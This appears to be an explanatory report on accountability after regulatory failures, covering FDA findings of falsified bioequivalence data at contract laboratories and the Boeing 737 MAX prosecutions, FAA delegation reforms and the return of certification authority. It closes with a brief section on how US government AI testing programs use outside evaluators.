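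Outside audits have a mixed record. At Raptim, an auditor hired by the CRO reported no evidence that anyone had reused samples. The FDA replied that it would not expect study records to document falsification. In 2012, it had set stricter terms for audits of some Cetero studies. The FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* required the auditor to be independent of both Cetero and the sponsor, follow an FDA audit plan and check all of Cetero's work on the study, including the raw electronic data. The sponsor had to submit the full report regardless of the findings. These terms were appropriate for Cetero because the raw files could reveal manipulation, but they would be less useful if someone switched tubes before the machine recorded anything.

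India, where the five most recent CROs are based, has tightened its rules. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Finds ‘Significant’ Data Integrity Breaches In CRO Raptim Studies* notes that the Raptim announcement came just as CROs in India had to begin registering with the country's central drug licensing authority. Registration gives that authority a list of laboratories to oversee and an approval it can revoke, but it does not verify any particular study. RAPS's *Asia-Pacific Roundup* reports that India also bars applicants who submit fake or misleading documents from filing further requests. The FDA has expanded unannounced inspections abroad, which give laboratories less time to prepare, although Pink Sheet warns that staffing problems could slow them.

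In November 2026 the FDA announced that it would test more prescription drugs itself (Roy, 2026, *FDA to Expand Prescription Drug Testing After ProPublica Revealed Safety Concerns*). The program checks for impurities and other quality problems, so it may catch a badly made pill, but a chemical test of a pill does not measure how much of the drug reaches a patient's blood.

### What could still go undetected

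Statistical screening works best at detecting copied data. In the known cases, someone had apparently used the same blood or skin twice, or reversed the results for a whole block of volunteers, and both left patterns that software can find. A laboratory that replaced a few samples with blood from people outside the study would leave no matching pair of results in the application. Someone who invented numbers with realistic variation might also escape notice, especially if they changed the data only enough to bring a narrowly failing study within the limits.

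Fraud in the clinic is harder still to detect. If staff gave volunteers the original drug on both occasions, the blood samples would be genuine, the laboratory could measure them honestly and every later record would be consistent. The retained drug samples would look normal too, because they were never given to volunteers. To detect the fraud, an inspector would need a witness, a discrepancy in the pill count or some other mistake. In its letter to Synapse, the FDA acknowledged that someone could interfere at several stages of a study.

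Dishonest laboratories can also learn from the FDA's methods. After the inspections, Panexcell wrote a procedure for checking similar profiles, and Synapse developed software that found three of four suspicious pairs the FDA had identified in one study. Such software can help a laboratory catch accidental mix-ups, but it can also be used to remove evidence of falsification before a study is submitted.

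Nobody knows how common undetected falsification is. The count of six firms in 15 years includes only those the FDA caught and named, and Cetero's chemists had falsified records for four years before Briscoe called. To get a better estimate, the FDA would have to inspect a random sample of studies and repeat some of them, including some with normal-looking results, at other laboratories.

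## Who answered for the failures

Boeing was held accountable after the MAX crashes on all three parts of Bovens's test (explanation, judgment and consequences), although it negotiated much of the judgment with prosecutors. The regulators that had accepted the wrong findings were held far less accountable.

### A charge about pilot training

On January 7, 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States. The same day it filed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors would hold back the charge for three years while Boeing met certain conditions. Boeing agreed to pay $2.51 billion and accepted responsibility for the conduct the agreement described.

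The charge against Boeing covered only a small part of what had gone wrong. Prosecutors accused the company of deceiving the Aircraft Evaluation Group (AEG), which decided how much training MAX pilots needed and had let Boeing take MCAS out of the manual. The AEG did not decide whether the airplane was airworthy.

The US Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025) contains an account of the deception that Boeing accepted. In June 2015 Boeing told the AEG that MCAS could activate only in a sharp, high-speed turn outside normal airline flying. It then redesigned MCAS to work across nearly the airplane's whole speed range. In August 2016 the AEG, unaware of the change, provisionally chose a level of training that pilots could complete in a few hours on a tablet. Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots learned of the wider range that November and deliberately kept it from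 the AEG.

Because of how prosecutors framed the charge, no criminal court had to decide whether MCAS should have relied on one sensor, or whether the FAA should have let Boeing's ODA unit approve it. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that later heard the case, attributed the crashes to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes to MCAS and did not mention the sensor (*In re Naoise Connolly Ryan*, 2026).

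Prosecutors also decided that Boeing did not need an independent monitor. One reason they gave in the US Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* was that other Boeing employees had told FAA airworthiness staff about the wider speed range. FAA test pilots knew about it, so the agency's failure to share information internally helped Boeing.

Another reason was that the misconduct was neither widespread nor "facilitated by senior management." Three members of the House Transportation Committee, including its chair, challenged this in November 2021. They pointed out that several employees took part in the 2013 decision to play down MCAS, and that the minutes identified none of them as technical pilots. The MAX's chief project engineer had also told the committee that avoiding simulator training was a design objective. The minutes are good evidence that more than two people wanted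 to limit what regulators heard about MCAS. They don't show that senior executives knew of the later deception, and the objective of avoiding simulator training doesn't show that executives ordered it.

### Breach, plea and dismissal

In May 2024 the Justice Department found that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to run an adequate anti-fraud program. The evidence came mainly from Boeing's factories. In April 2024, for example, Boeing disclosed that employees at its 787 plant in South Carolina had stamped work as complete when some required steps had not been done. Boeing relies on those stamps when it certifies to the FAA that a finished airplane is airworthy.

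In July 2024, Boeing agreed to plead guilty, pay another $243.6 million fine, spend at least $455 million on compliance and safety, and accept an independent monitor, according to JURIST's *Boeing will plead guilty to fraud conspiracy in US criminal case* (2024). Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December, partly because it let Boeing veto the government's choice of monitor.

In May 2025 the government gave up on a conviction, signed a non-prosecution agreement with Boeing and asked Judge O'Connor to dismiss the charge. Under the agreement, Boeing would hire a compliance consultant of its choosing instead of accepting a monitor.

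| | 2021 agreement | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| New fine | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| Compensation for victims' families | $500 million | $444.5 million |
| Compensation for airlines | $1.77 billion | None |
| Required spending on compliance, quality and safety | No set amount | At least $455 million |
| Total | $2.51 billion | $1.14 billion |

The fine was less than a tenth of the 2021 total. Most of the total compensated airlines for the grounding of their MAXs, and Boeing could count payments it had already made. The fine equaled what Boeing had expected to save by avoiding simulator training. A fine that only takes back the gain is a weak deterrent, because a company that might escape detection can still expect to profit. The second fine brought the combined fines to twice the expected saving, which the department considered the legal maximum. They were still only about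 2 percent of the more than $20 billion that the crashes and grounding cost Boeing.

Judge O'Connor dismissed the charge against Boeing on November 6, 2025, but criticized the deal. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (US District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), he agreed with the families who opposed the deal that it "fails to secure the necessary accountability." He called the government's argument that it might lose at trial "unserious," because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession. But under the appeals court's precedents, he could not refuse a dismissal just because he disagreed with it. He needed evidence of bad faith or something close to it.

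The government had reasonable financial grounds to settle. It calculated that a conviction could not have produced a larger fine, and the settlement compensated the families without the delay of a trial. Some families supported the settlement, while others wanted the case to go to court. A trial could have required witnesses to answer questions in public under oath, and a jury would have decided the verdict.

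The families who objected had been fighting the government since 2021. In February 2020 the Justice Department had told a representative of the Ethiopian Airlines families that Boeing was not under criminal investigation, and it later apologized for what it called an internal miscommunication. In October 2022 Judge O'Connor ruled that relatives of the dead were crime victims under federal law. In February 2023 he found that prosecutors had violated their rights by not consulting them before the 2021 deal with Boeing, but he left the deal in place.

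When the families appealed, the Fifth Circuit ruled in December 2023 that their challenge to the 2021 agreement was premature. In March 2026 it held that the challenge was moot because Boeing's breach had ended the agreement. The families' lawyer complained in The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (2026) that the court had first ruled the challenge too early and then too late. The court also found that prosecutors had consulted the families properly about the 2025 agreement, and that it had no power to review whether the dismissal was in the public interest. It refused to rehear the case in May 2026, and its decision took effect on June 18, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

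Families could also sue Boeing for damages. In one case, an Illinois federal jury awarded $29 million to the family of a UN engineer who died on the Ethiopian flight, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*.

### The trial of Mark Forkner

Mark Forkner had been Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX. When his trial ended in March 2022, he was the only individual charged with a crime over the airplane, according to Plane & Pilot's *Boeing Test Pilot Found Not Guilty For His Role in MCAS Fiasco*.

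A grand jury had indicted him in October 2021 on six counts, accusing him of deceiving the AEG and defrauding Boeing's airline customers. The court dismissed the two counts of fraud involving aircraft parts before the trial. On March 23, 2022, a jury acquitted him of the other four counts, all for wire fraud, after deliberating for less than two hours.

Prosecutors relied on Forkner's messages to colleagues, especially one in which he wrote that he had unknowingly misled regulators. That message helped the prosecution by suggesting that he had learned the AEG was misinformed, but it also helped the defense by suggesting that nobody had told him earlier about the change to MCAS. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had kept him uninformed. CBS News' *Former Boeing test pilot Mark Forkner found not guilty of deceiving FAA* reports that his lawyers called him a scapegoat for Boeing and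 FAA officials who wanted to avoid blame.

Juries don't give reasons, so the verdict doesn't show whether this one accepted the scapegoat argument. The result is odd because Boeing had admitted deceiving the AEG through two of its technical pilots, and the jury then acquitted Forkner, the only one prosecutors had charged. But Forkner was not a party to Boeing's agreement, and prosecutors had to prove their case against him beyond a reasonable doubt.

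Forkner's team supplied information for the training decision, while a separate group at Boeing dealt with the FAA on airworthiness. Even convicting Forkner would therefore have settled little about who was responsible for MCAS's design or approval. When the government later cited his acquittal as a reason not to take Boeing to trial, O'Connor replied that Forkner's defense and the government's case against Boeing had both blamed the company's culture.

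### What FAA officials had to explain

The House committee held five public hearings and interviewed dozens of current and former Boeing and FAA employees. In its report, the committee blamed the crashes partly on "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA," as quoted in WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*.

Individual officials explained less. House staff criticized Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, for knowing too little about the MAX's problems and the accidents. An FAA lawyer warned at his interview that Bahrami would find it hard to recall documents and events because the staff had refused to supply their questions in advance, according to Fortune (2020). The Senate Commerce Committee asked to interview 21 FAA employees, and the agency made 10 available. Three others left the FAA before the committee could speak to them. The agency did not answer,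 or only partly answered, more than half of the committee's requests for information. Ongoing criminal investigations caused some of the delay, but the committee also concluded that senior FAA leaders "may have obstructed" the inspector general's review of the crashes.

The same committee found that the FAA had not held senior managers accountable for decades of poor inspector training. This finding does not concern the MAX certification.

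There is no public record of the FAA disciplining any official for accepting the findings on MCAS. Bahrami retired in June 2021. The month before his retirement became public, hundreds of relatives and friends of the dead demanded that the government remove him and three other officials, including the agency's head, Stephen Dickson, according to *Top FAA Safety Official Retires*. Officials described his departure as voluntary. Nadia Milleron, whose daughter died in the second crash, told World of Aviation that others who shared responsibility still worked at the FAA and had "never acknowledged the mistakes made." Public criticism can count as an informal consequence under Bovens's definition, but it is a poor substitute for a ruling on what a particular official should have done.

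Boeing's authorized representatives were easier for the FAA to act against, because the agency could restrict their work on its behalf without going to court. One had agreed to the 2013 plan for describing MCAS, and another had agreed to delay repairing the sensor alert. Asked at a House hearing in October 2021 whether anyone other than the two technical pilots had tried to play down MCAS, Dickson said he was "not aware of any particular individuals." In November 2021, three years after the Lion Air crash and more than a year after the committee published its evidence, the House members asked him whether the FAA had identified and interviewed the representative who agreed to the MCAS plan, and whether either representative still worked on the agency's behalf. They knew of no action the FAA had taken against Boeing over the alert.

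The FAA had removed designees rarely and slowly in the past, but it did pursue Boeing for interference by managers. In August 2020 it proposed a $184,522 penalty in one of the two cases that the FAA's *2021 Signed Interference Settlement Agreement* (2022) later settled. The agency also withdrew Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAXs, and later began to restore it.

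A good argument against punishing more people is that aviation safety depends on employees admitting mistakes, which they are less likely to do if an admission could end their careers. Airline pilots can report many of their own errors without facing discipline, through a program that excludes intentional disregard for safety, but in return they have to explain what happened. If the FAA had wanted to treat its own staff and Boeing's representatives the same way, it would still have needed a full account from each of them.

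US law largely shields the government from damages suits over its inspections, so civil courts were unlikely to demand that account.

### Laboratories, sponsors and drugs already on sale

The FDA's main sanction against CROs was to reject their data. This can ruin a laboratory, since sponsors have little use for studies the agency won't accept. Cetero filed for bankruptcy in 2012, the year after the FDA's public notice, and its successor closed in 2013. The FDA sent Panexcell and Synchron what it calls untitled letters, which set out its findings but impose no fine.

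Sponsors bore much of the cost of correcting the evidence. In September 2021 the FDA told companies that had used Panexcell or Synchron to repeat any study essential to a drug's approval. They had to use a different laboratory that had no known unresolved problems with its data. The order applied to both approved drugs and pending applications.

Sponsors had to repeat the studies even if they had not known about the misconduct. Having to pay for new studies gives sponsors a reason to check a laboratory before hiring it, and the FDA does not have to prove what each company knew. The requirement seems harsh on companies that could not have detected the misconduct, such as the sponsors of Raptim's skin studies, but sponsors chose the laboratories and stood to profit from the approvals.

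The FDA let generics that had relied on the two firms' data keep their approval and stay on sale, but changed their equivalence rating to "BX." This rating means the FDA lacks enough evidence to conclude that a generic is equivalent to the original. Doctors can still prescribe the drug, but the FDA no longer recommends that pharmacists automatically substitute it for the brand-name version. Generic companies get many of their sales through substitution, so a downgrade can be expensive.

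The agency also reviewed safety reports on the affected drugs and said it had found no signs of problems with their safety or quality "to date." This is some reassurance, particularly about sudden or unusual side effects, but it is much weaker evidence that the drugs worked as well as the originals. If a generic for high blood pressure delivered too little medicine, a patient's blood pressure might rise slightly, and the doctor would probably blame the disease or a missed dose. Few people would report it as a fault in the drug. Repeating the bioequivalence study directly tests whether the generic delivers too little medicine.

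ProPublica reported in 2013 that the FDA had approved about 100 drugs at least partly on the basis of Cetero's tests, and that it refused to name them because it considered the information commercially confidential. A sponsor's choice of laboratory can be a business secret. Naming the drugs could also have frightened patients into stopping treatment, which for some conditions would be more dangerous than taking a slightly weak generic.

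But secrecy left patients and doctors unable to watch for problems with a particular drug. In 2021 the FDA advised patients not to change their treatment without consulting a health professional, and it could have given the same advice alongside a list of names. The FDA publishes its equivalence ratings, so someone who looks up a drug can see a downgrade to BX, but not the reason for it. Without the names, outsiders also could not check how the FDA had handled each approval.

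### Whether anyone judged the regulators

| Party | Explanation | Judgment | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | To Congress, investigators and prosecutors | Admitted a crime; no trial | Fines, compensation and civil damages; charge dismissed |
| Mark Forkner | Through his lawyers at trial; he did not testify | Acquitted by a jury | Prosecution, but no sentence |
| Boeing's authorized representatives | Little in public about the decisions on MCAS and the alert | Criticized in the House report | No known loss of authority as of November 2021 |
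| FAA | To Congress, the inspector general and review panels | Mixed: faulted for weak oversight, but found to have followed its process | New legal duties |
| FAA officials | Some gave interviews; the Senate committee spoke to 10 of the 21 it requested | Criticized in reports | No known discipline; one retired |
| CROs | To the FDA | Data rejected by the FDA | Lost use of their studies; Cetero went bankrupt |
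| Sponsors | To the FDA, about their applications | Told their evidence was inadequate | Repeat studies and BX ratings |
| FDA | To reporters and in public notices | No known formal judgment of its reviewers | Changed its methods; no known discipline |

The legal consequences in aviation fell on Boeing and, for a time, on one of its former employees, while in drug testing they fell on the laboratories and their customers. The FDA could act faster than a prosecutor because it could refuse to rely on a study without establishing who had swapped a sample. Refusing the study protects future decisions, but the person who falsified the data may remain unidentified.

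Investigators disagreed about whether the FAA should have accepted the MCAS findings, and none of them could discipline the officials involved. The criminal case could not resolve either problem, because prosecutors treated the FAA as the victim of Boeing's deception. They did not need to prove that the agency had been careful, and Boeing had little reason to argue otherwise because it had admitted the offense.

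The FDA's decisions received even less outside scrutiny. The agency inspected the laboratories, decided which studies to reject and controlled whether the names of the affected drugs were released. Its notice on Panexcell and Synchron covers misconduct at the two firms but not the conduct of the FDA reviewers who had accepted their studies. Those reviewers may have had a good defense where the applications showed no sign of the fraud. But an outside investigator with access to the review files could have asked whether anyone at the FDA had compared the two groups of volunteers in Synchron's study before approval and, if not, whether the agency's procedures had called for it.

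## What changed in FAA delegation after the crashes

Congress responded to the crashes by changing the rules for delegation in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law on December 27, 2020. The Act kept Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), but gave the FAA more control over who acts on its behalf and required manufacturers to disclose more to the agency. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Act also repealed two 2018 provisions that had directed the FAA to streamline certification, partly by making full use of delegation.

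### Choosing and protecting the representatives

Boeing used to appoint its own representatives. Since January 1, 2022, the FAA has had to approve or reject each new one within 30 days of the company's application. A nominee needs the right technical skills, knowledge of the regulations, good moral character and no recent record of serious FAA enforcement. A company with FAA-approved safeguards may let a nominee start work during the review, but if the FAA then rejects the nominee, it must review all of that work. The U.S. Code's *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members* still contained the approval requirement in August 2026.

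This restores part of the older system, in which the FAA chose each designated engineering representative. It would probably have made little difference to MCAS. The representatives who knew about the software's problems seem to have understood them well enough but discussed them only with colleagues at Boeing.

The Act's rules on direct contact address that silence better. Boeing had put managers between its representatives and the FAA, and some FAA managers had reportedly asked General Electric's representatives not to call. Now neither the company nor the agency may stop representatives from talking to the FAA staff assigned to them. The FAA must also assign safety advisors to the ODA units at large airplane and engine manufacturers to stay in regular contact with the representatives. A representative still has to decide that a concern is worth raising, and colleagues could still dismiss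 it because no requirement has been broken, as they did in 2016.

The Act also made it illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA. This ban, in the U.S. Code section *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members*, was also in force in August 2026. The section defines interference as "blatant or egregious statements or behavior," such as threats, or the presence of other duties that conflict with the member's FAA work.

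The second part of that definition may cover some of the complaints in Boeing's 2016 survey, where respondents blamed heavy workloads and dual roles. A quietly damaging performance review would be harder to fit under the first part. The ban also applies only to companies that make airliners, so supervisors at GE Aviation, which makes engines, could still give an engineer the conflicting responsibilities that Richard Kucera objected to.

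Companies remain responsible for investigating complaints of interference, though they must tell the FAA about each complaint and its outcome. Boeing's record gives some reason to doubt this arrangement. Its ODA unit completed seven internal audits in 2018 and 2019 and found no violations of FAA rules on undue pressure, yet one audit noted a lack of confidence that reporting pressure would protect unit members.

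The fines are also small. Under the U.S. Code, a supervisor who interferes faces the general civil penalty for aviation violations, which the section *Civil penalties* caps at $75,000, but only $1,100 for an individual, before any adjustment for inflation. A manager trying to deliver an airliner on time is unlikely to worry much about $1,100, though a public finding of interference could do more damage to the manager's career.

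### What manufacturers must now disclose

The Act's disclosure rules address the failure over MCAS most directly. Manufacturers must give the FAA design and operating details of certain automated systems, including how they can fail and whether a failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. They must also disclose any poor handling characteristic that requires software to make the airplane comply with the regulations, which describes the low-speed version of MCAS almost exactly. The duty also covers new information, so Boeing could not now lawfully withhold details of a redesign like the one in March 2016.

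A company that breaks the disclosure rules faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Boeing would have lost at least $200 million on its Southwest order alone if the FAA had required simulator training. Fines for several violations could add up, and prosecutors can still bring fraud charges, but the penalty is too low to deter a company that expects to save hundreds of millions of dollars. The FAA can also fine individuals who knowingly make false statements about the required disclosures on a company's behalf.

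The Act also limits what the FAA can delegate. The agency must check assumptions about human behavior before it delegates critical findings, and it must set several points during a certification at which it reconsiders whether a system is novel or unusual. On the MAX, an FAA engineer recommended delegating MCAS without knowing about the redesign. A scheduled review just before that decision would have given him a reason to ask whether the system had changed, but he would still have needed an honest answer.

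The Act is weaker on changes to existing models. For each application for a new type of airliner, the FAA must assemble a team of specialists from the agency and from bodies such as NASA and the Air Force. The MAX would not have had such a team, because Boeing applied to amend an old certificate. For amended certificates, Congress told the FAA to write rules by the end of 2022 requiring a safety assessment, with its underlying data and assumptions, for every change the agency considers significant. The FAA's new role in deciding which changes are significant matters because Boeing had not shared its hazard assessments of MCAS and had listed the software under "System revisions."

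Several shorter provisions respond to particular episodes in the MAX and 787 programs:

| Rule in the 2020 Act | Episode it addresses |
|---|---|
| Manufacturers may not offer buyers rebates or other incentives tied to pilot training | Boeing promised Southwest a discount if MAX pilots needed simulator sessions |
| Manuals must describe automated flight controls and how to respond when they fail | Boeing removed MCAS from the flight crew's manual |
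| Applicants amending a certificate must support their assumptions about pilots' response times with tests, analysis or similar evidence | Boeing kept assuming four seconds after a test pilot took more than 10 |
| Manufacturers face up to $1 million for each airplane they present for certification that does not match its approved design | Boeing delivered MAXs without a working sensor alert |
| FAA staff may not earn bonuses for meeting certification deadlines | FAA staff complained that delivery schedules were driving delegation |
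| The FAA must decide appeals in writing, and its staff may not discuss them privately with the company | FAA managers reversed a decision on the 787's lightning protection within a week |

These rules have been law since December 2020, but the FAA was slow to carry out some of them. In AVweb's *Senate Committee Interviews Nolen On FAA Safety, Certification Reform*, Billy Nolen, then the FAA's acting head, said the agency had met over 60 percent of the Act's requirements. Senators complained about delays, particularly to a review of whether the FAA had the staff and expertise it needed. Congress had set a September 2021 deadline for that review and authorized $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep specialists. The FAA reauthorization bill that became law on May 16, 2024, renewed parts of the Act and included sections on training unit members and sharing good practice between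 ODA holders.

### The inspector general's 14 recommendations

In a February 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation's inspector general made 14 recommendations, and the FAA agreed to all of them. Some, such as requiring companies to submit their failure analyses with the key assumptions marked, overlapped with the new law. Others concerned the FAA's own practices, such as making sure its staff learned of changes to a safety assessment even after flight tests had begun, and sharing information among the certification, flight-test and training offices. The inspector general also asked the FAA to find out how many unit members worked on designs as well as checking them, and whether Boeing had kept the promises in its 2015 settlement.

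Two of the 14 recommendations were still open in June 2026, more than five years later. One was to update the FAA's rule on changed products to deal properly with new technology in existing models. The other was to give the Aircraft Evaluation Group, whose staff let Boeing take MCAS out of the manual, formal procedures for recording its approvals and operational flight tests.

Completing 12 of the 14 recommendations is real progress, but the two that remain are closely tied to what went wrong. A written record of what the evaluators believed they were approving might have exposed their misunderstanding of MCAS, and would have made it easier to establish afterward who had misled whom. Closing a recommendation also shows only that the auditors accepted the FAA's evidence that it had acted, not that the action worked.

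### The expert panel

Congress also wanted outsiders to examine the ODA holders themselves, so the Act set up a 24-member panel that included people from NASA, the FAA, airlines, unions and four ODA holders. The panel's job was to judge safety culture at the airliner manufacturers and whether the companies made sound decisions with their delegated authority. The panel could visit a company's sites, read confidential records and interview employees if a majority of members considered it necessary, whereas the Special Committee had relied heavily on briefings.

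A finding needed the support of ten members to go in the report. A recommendation needed 18 votes, so any seven members could block one. Members who disagreed could add their views in an appendix. The 18-vote threshold makes the panel's recommendations hard to dismiss as the opinion of one faction, but it may also have kept out those the industry or the FAA liked least.

The panel reported in February 2024, more than three years after Congress created it. It made 53 recommendations: 44 for Boeing, seven for the FAA and two for both. In the *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024), the FAA agreed with all of them. It said it was tracking each one.

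The Act gave the FAA a year from receiving the recommendations to decide whether each airliner manufacturer could safely perform everything the agency had delegated to it. In 2021 the inspector general found that the structure of Boeing's ODA unit did not give its members enough independence, and some members still reported fearing retaliation in Boeing's 2022 survey. The FAA renewed Boeing's ODA for three years in May 2025.

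### The door-plug accident

On January 5, 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, came off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at 16,000 feet. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to the head of the FAA that seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and that the result might have been catastrophic at cruising altitude.

Mechanics at Boeing's Renton factory had removed the plug for repairs and not properly refitted the four bolts that hold it in place. The National Transportation Safety Board also found gaps in Boeing's quality assurance and ineffective FAA oversight of how the company removed and reinstalled parts, according to Focal News' *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit* (2026).

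The door plug failure was a production error, whereas the MCAS failure was a design error. The FAA approves a design once and then lets the company manufacture it under a production certificate. An airworthiness certificate confirms that each finished airplane matches the design and is safe to fly. The MCAS flaw was in the approved design, so every MAX had it. The approved design for the door plug included the bolts, but the factory did not follow it.

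The accident is therefore a poor test of the new rules on delegating design work, but it does help in judging another change the FAA made after the crashes. In 2019 the agency stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX and began issuing them itself. It did the same for the 787 in 2022 because of quality problems in production. By January 2024 the FAA had been issuing every MAX certificate for more than four years. Its own staff had therefore cleared the Alaska airplane, but this did not prevent the accident.

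An inspector of a finished airplane depends on the checks made while it was being built, and those checks also had weaknesses. Boeing let employees inspect their own work in some fabrication and sub-assembly jobs, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2024). The FAA acknowledged to the subcommittee that this appeared to be an inherent conflict of interest.

The FAA oversees production and delegation through separate programs. In a letter released by the Senate Commerce Committee, the FAA described one kind of audit for a manufacturer's production system, carried out at least every 24 months at a company like Boeing, and another for ODA holders. An improvement in one program is therefore little evidence of improvement in the other.

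The inspector general had already begun an audit of production oversight when the door plug came off. According to AVweb's *DOT To Audit FAA Oversight Of Boeing 737 And 787 Production*, people had complained to Congress, the FAA and the inspector general about defects and undue pressure on the 737 and 787 lines. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues Are Not Effective* (2024) concluded that the FAA's processes for finding and fixing these production problems were not effective.

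AIN's *DOT IG* (2024) reports that the FAA did not use data to decide what to audit. The agency also did not require its inspectors to review first article inspections, which are meant to show that a manufacturing process can produce a part correctly. FAA policy called for 18 audits a year for all of Boeing and its suppliers, which the inspector general considered inadequate for such a large company. Anchorage Daily News' *FAA’s failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog* (2024) adds that the agency had no effective system for overseeing individual Boeing factories. The inspector general made 16 recommendations, according to Flying's *DOT Audit*.

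### Alternating weeks

On September 29, 2025, the FAA began letting Boeing's unit issue airworthiness certificates again for some MAXs and 787s, with the unit and the FAA alternating weeks. The FAA (2025) said this would free inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly, look for trends and check that employees could report safety problems without fear of retribution.

The FAA (2026) said that over eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" whether Boeing or the government issued the certificates. It returned full authority for both models to Boeing on July 20, 2026.

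Alternating weeks was a sensible way to compare Boeing's representatives with FAA inspectors. Both groups dealt with airplanes from the same factories over the same months, so a bad batch of parts or a shortage of experienced mechanics should have affected them about equally. A before-and-after comparison could not have separated leniency from changes in the factory. If Boeing's representatives had been much more lenient than the FAA inspectors, the difference should have shown up in the findings.

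But the FAA did not publish the number of findings or define "comparable" in its announcement. Boeing also knew which weeks were its own and that good results would help it regain its authority. It has less reason to impress the FAA now that the trial is over.

Eight months is also too short to say much about rare defects. At 42 MAXs a month, the rate Focal News gives for November 2026, Boeing would have built 336 in eight months and certified at most about 168 of them. Suppose a dangerous defect affects one airplane in 1,000 and inspectors always notice it. The chance that none of the 168 has it is 0.999^168, or about 85 percent. Even a defect on one airplane in 100 would have an 18 percent chance of not appearing. The comparison can reveal a large difference in how often the two groups found ordinary defects, but not whether either group would catch a rare, dangerous one such as an unsecured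 door plug.

The trial also provides no evidence about design approval. If the FAA had run the same trial in 2018, MAXs with a dangerous version of MCAS would have passed in both sets of weeks, because they matched the design the FAA had approved. Mistakes in design approval are harder to contain because they affect every airplane of that model.

### Whether the FAA returned the authority too early

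The FAA argues that Boeing earned the authority back. The agency withheld it for seven years on the MAX and four on the 787, returned it in stages and checked the results before going further. It still audits the factories and can take the authority away again. The door-plug accident supports this argument because it suggests that inspectors may do more good on the assembly line than at the end of it. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford said inspectors would now spend more time identifying risks "earlier in the manufacturing process."

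Other events in 2026 give reason for caution. In November the FAA ordered inspections of 787s because Boeing lacked records of some production checks, which raised concerns that lightning could ignite a fuel tank (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Orders 787 Inspections Over Missing Boeing Records*). Boeing also paid a $3.1 million FAA penalty for production and safety violations on the 737, and the payment was not disclosed at first (Ryan, September 2026, *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*). Neither event shows that quality fell after July, because penalties can come years after the violations and missing records are often discovered long after the work. The 787 order does show that a signed certificate can be based on incomplete records.

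Boeing is also trying to raise MAX production from 42 to 47 a month while cutting about 2,500 jobs from its commercial airplane business, and its representatives are again signing off on finished airplanes. The company says it will not rush the increase, but schedule pressure was one of the main complaints in its 2016 survey.

The FAA's decision to return the final signature to Boeing was probably reasonable, since keeping it had not stopped the door-plug accident and the agency had at least some comparative evidence. The timing was less justified. In 2024 the inspector general found the FAA's oversight of Boeing's production ineffective, and the agency now relies more heavily on that oversight. The FAA issued a new order on supervising manufacturers and their suppliers, *Certificate Management of Production Approval Holders* (2026), only two months before it restored Boeing's authority.

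The inspector general announced another audit in November 2026, four months after the restoration. The auditors will examine how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers in the United States and abroad, which the office last audited in 2008. They will also review the agency's recently revised method for assessing risk at manufacturers, according to the German trade site airliners.de in *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*. If the FAA had waited for the results, it would have had an independent opinion on whether the inspectors it was moving to the assembly line were checking the right things.

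The announced scope covers manufacturing, so the audit is unlikely to show whether the 2020 Act has fixed the delegation of design work. To find out, auditors could pick a new flight-control feature that the FAA has delegated since the Act and compare what the company's engineers knew about it with what the FAA knew when it delegated the work.

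## How government AI testing programs use outside evaluators

Public bodies in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union test advanced AI models for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. All three choose and pay outside organizations to do part of this work.

### CAISI and its contractors

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that specializes in measurement. President Trump has campaigned to rename AI "Super Intelligence" (Hendrix, *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?*, 2026), and in 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its earlier agreements and contracts use the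 old name.

In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that evaluators can see what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

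Evaluators from other agencies can join this testing and give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts that CAISI convenes from across the government. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations and coordinates with the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. A single conclusion about a model may therefore combine work by several agencies, the developer and a contractor.

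CAISI's own staff do much of the testing. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes separate teams for chemical and biological risks and for cyberattacks, each of which develops, runs and interprets evaluations. CAISI also asked for outside help with chemical and biological testing in 2025. The solicitation, reproduced in G2Xchange's *DEVELOP EVALUATIONS AND BENCHMARKS FOR ASSESSING CHEMICAL AND BIOLOGICAL CAPABILITIES*, invited bidders to provide or develop evaluations and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) as the government needed them.

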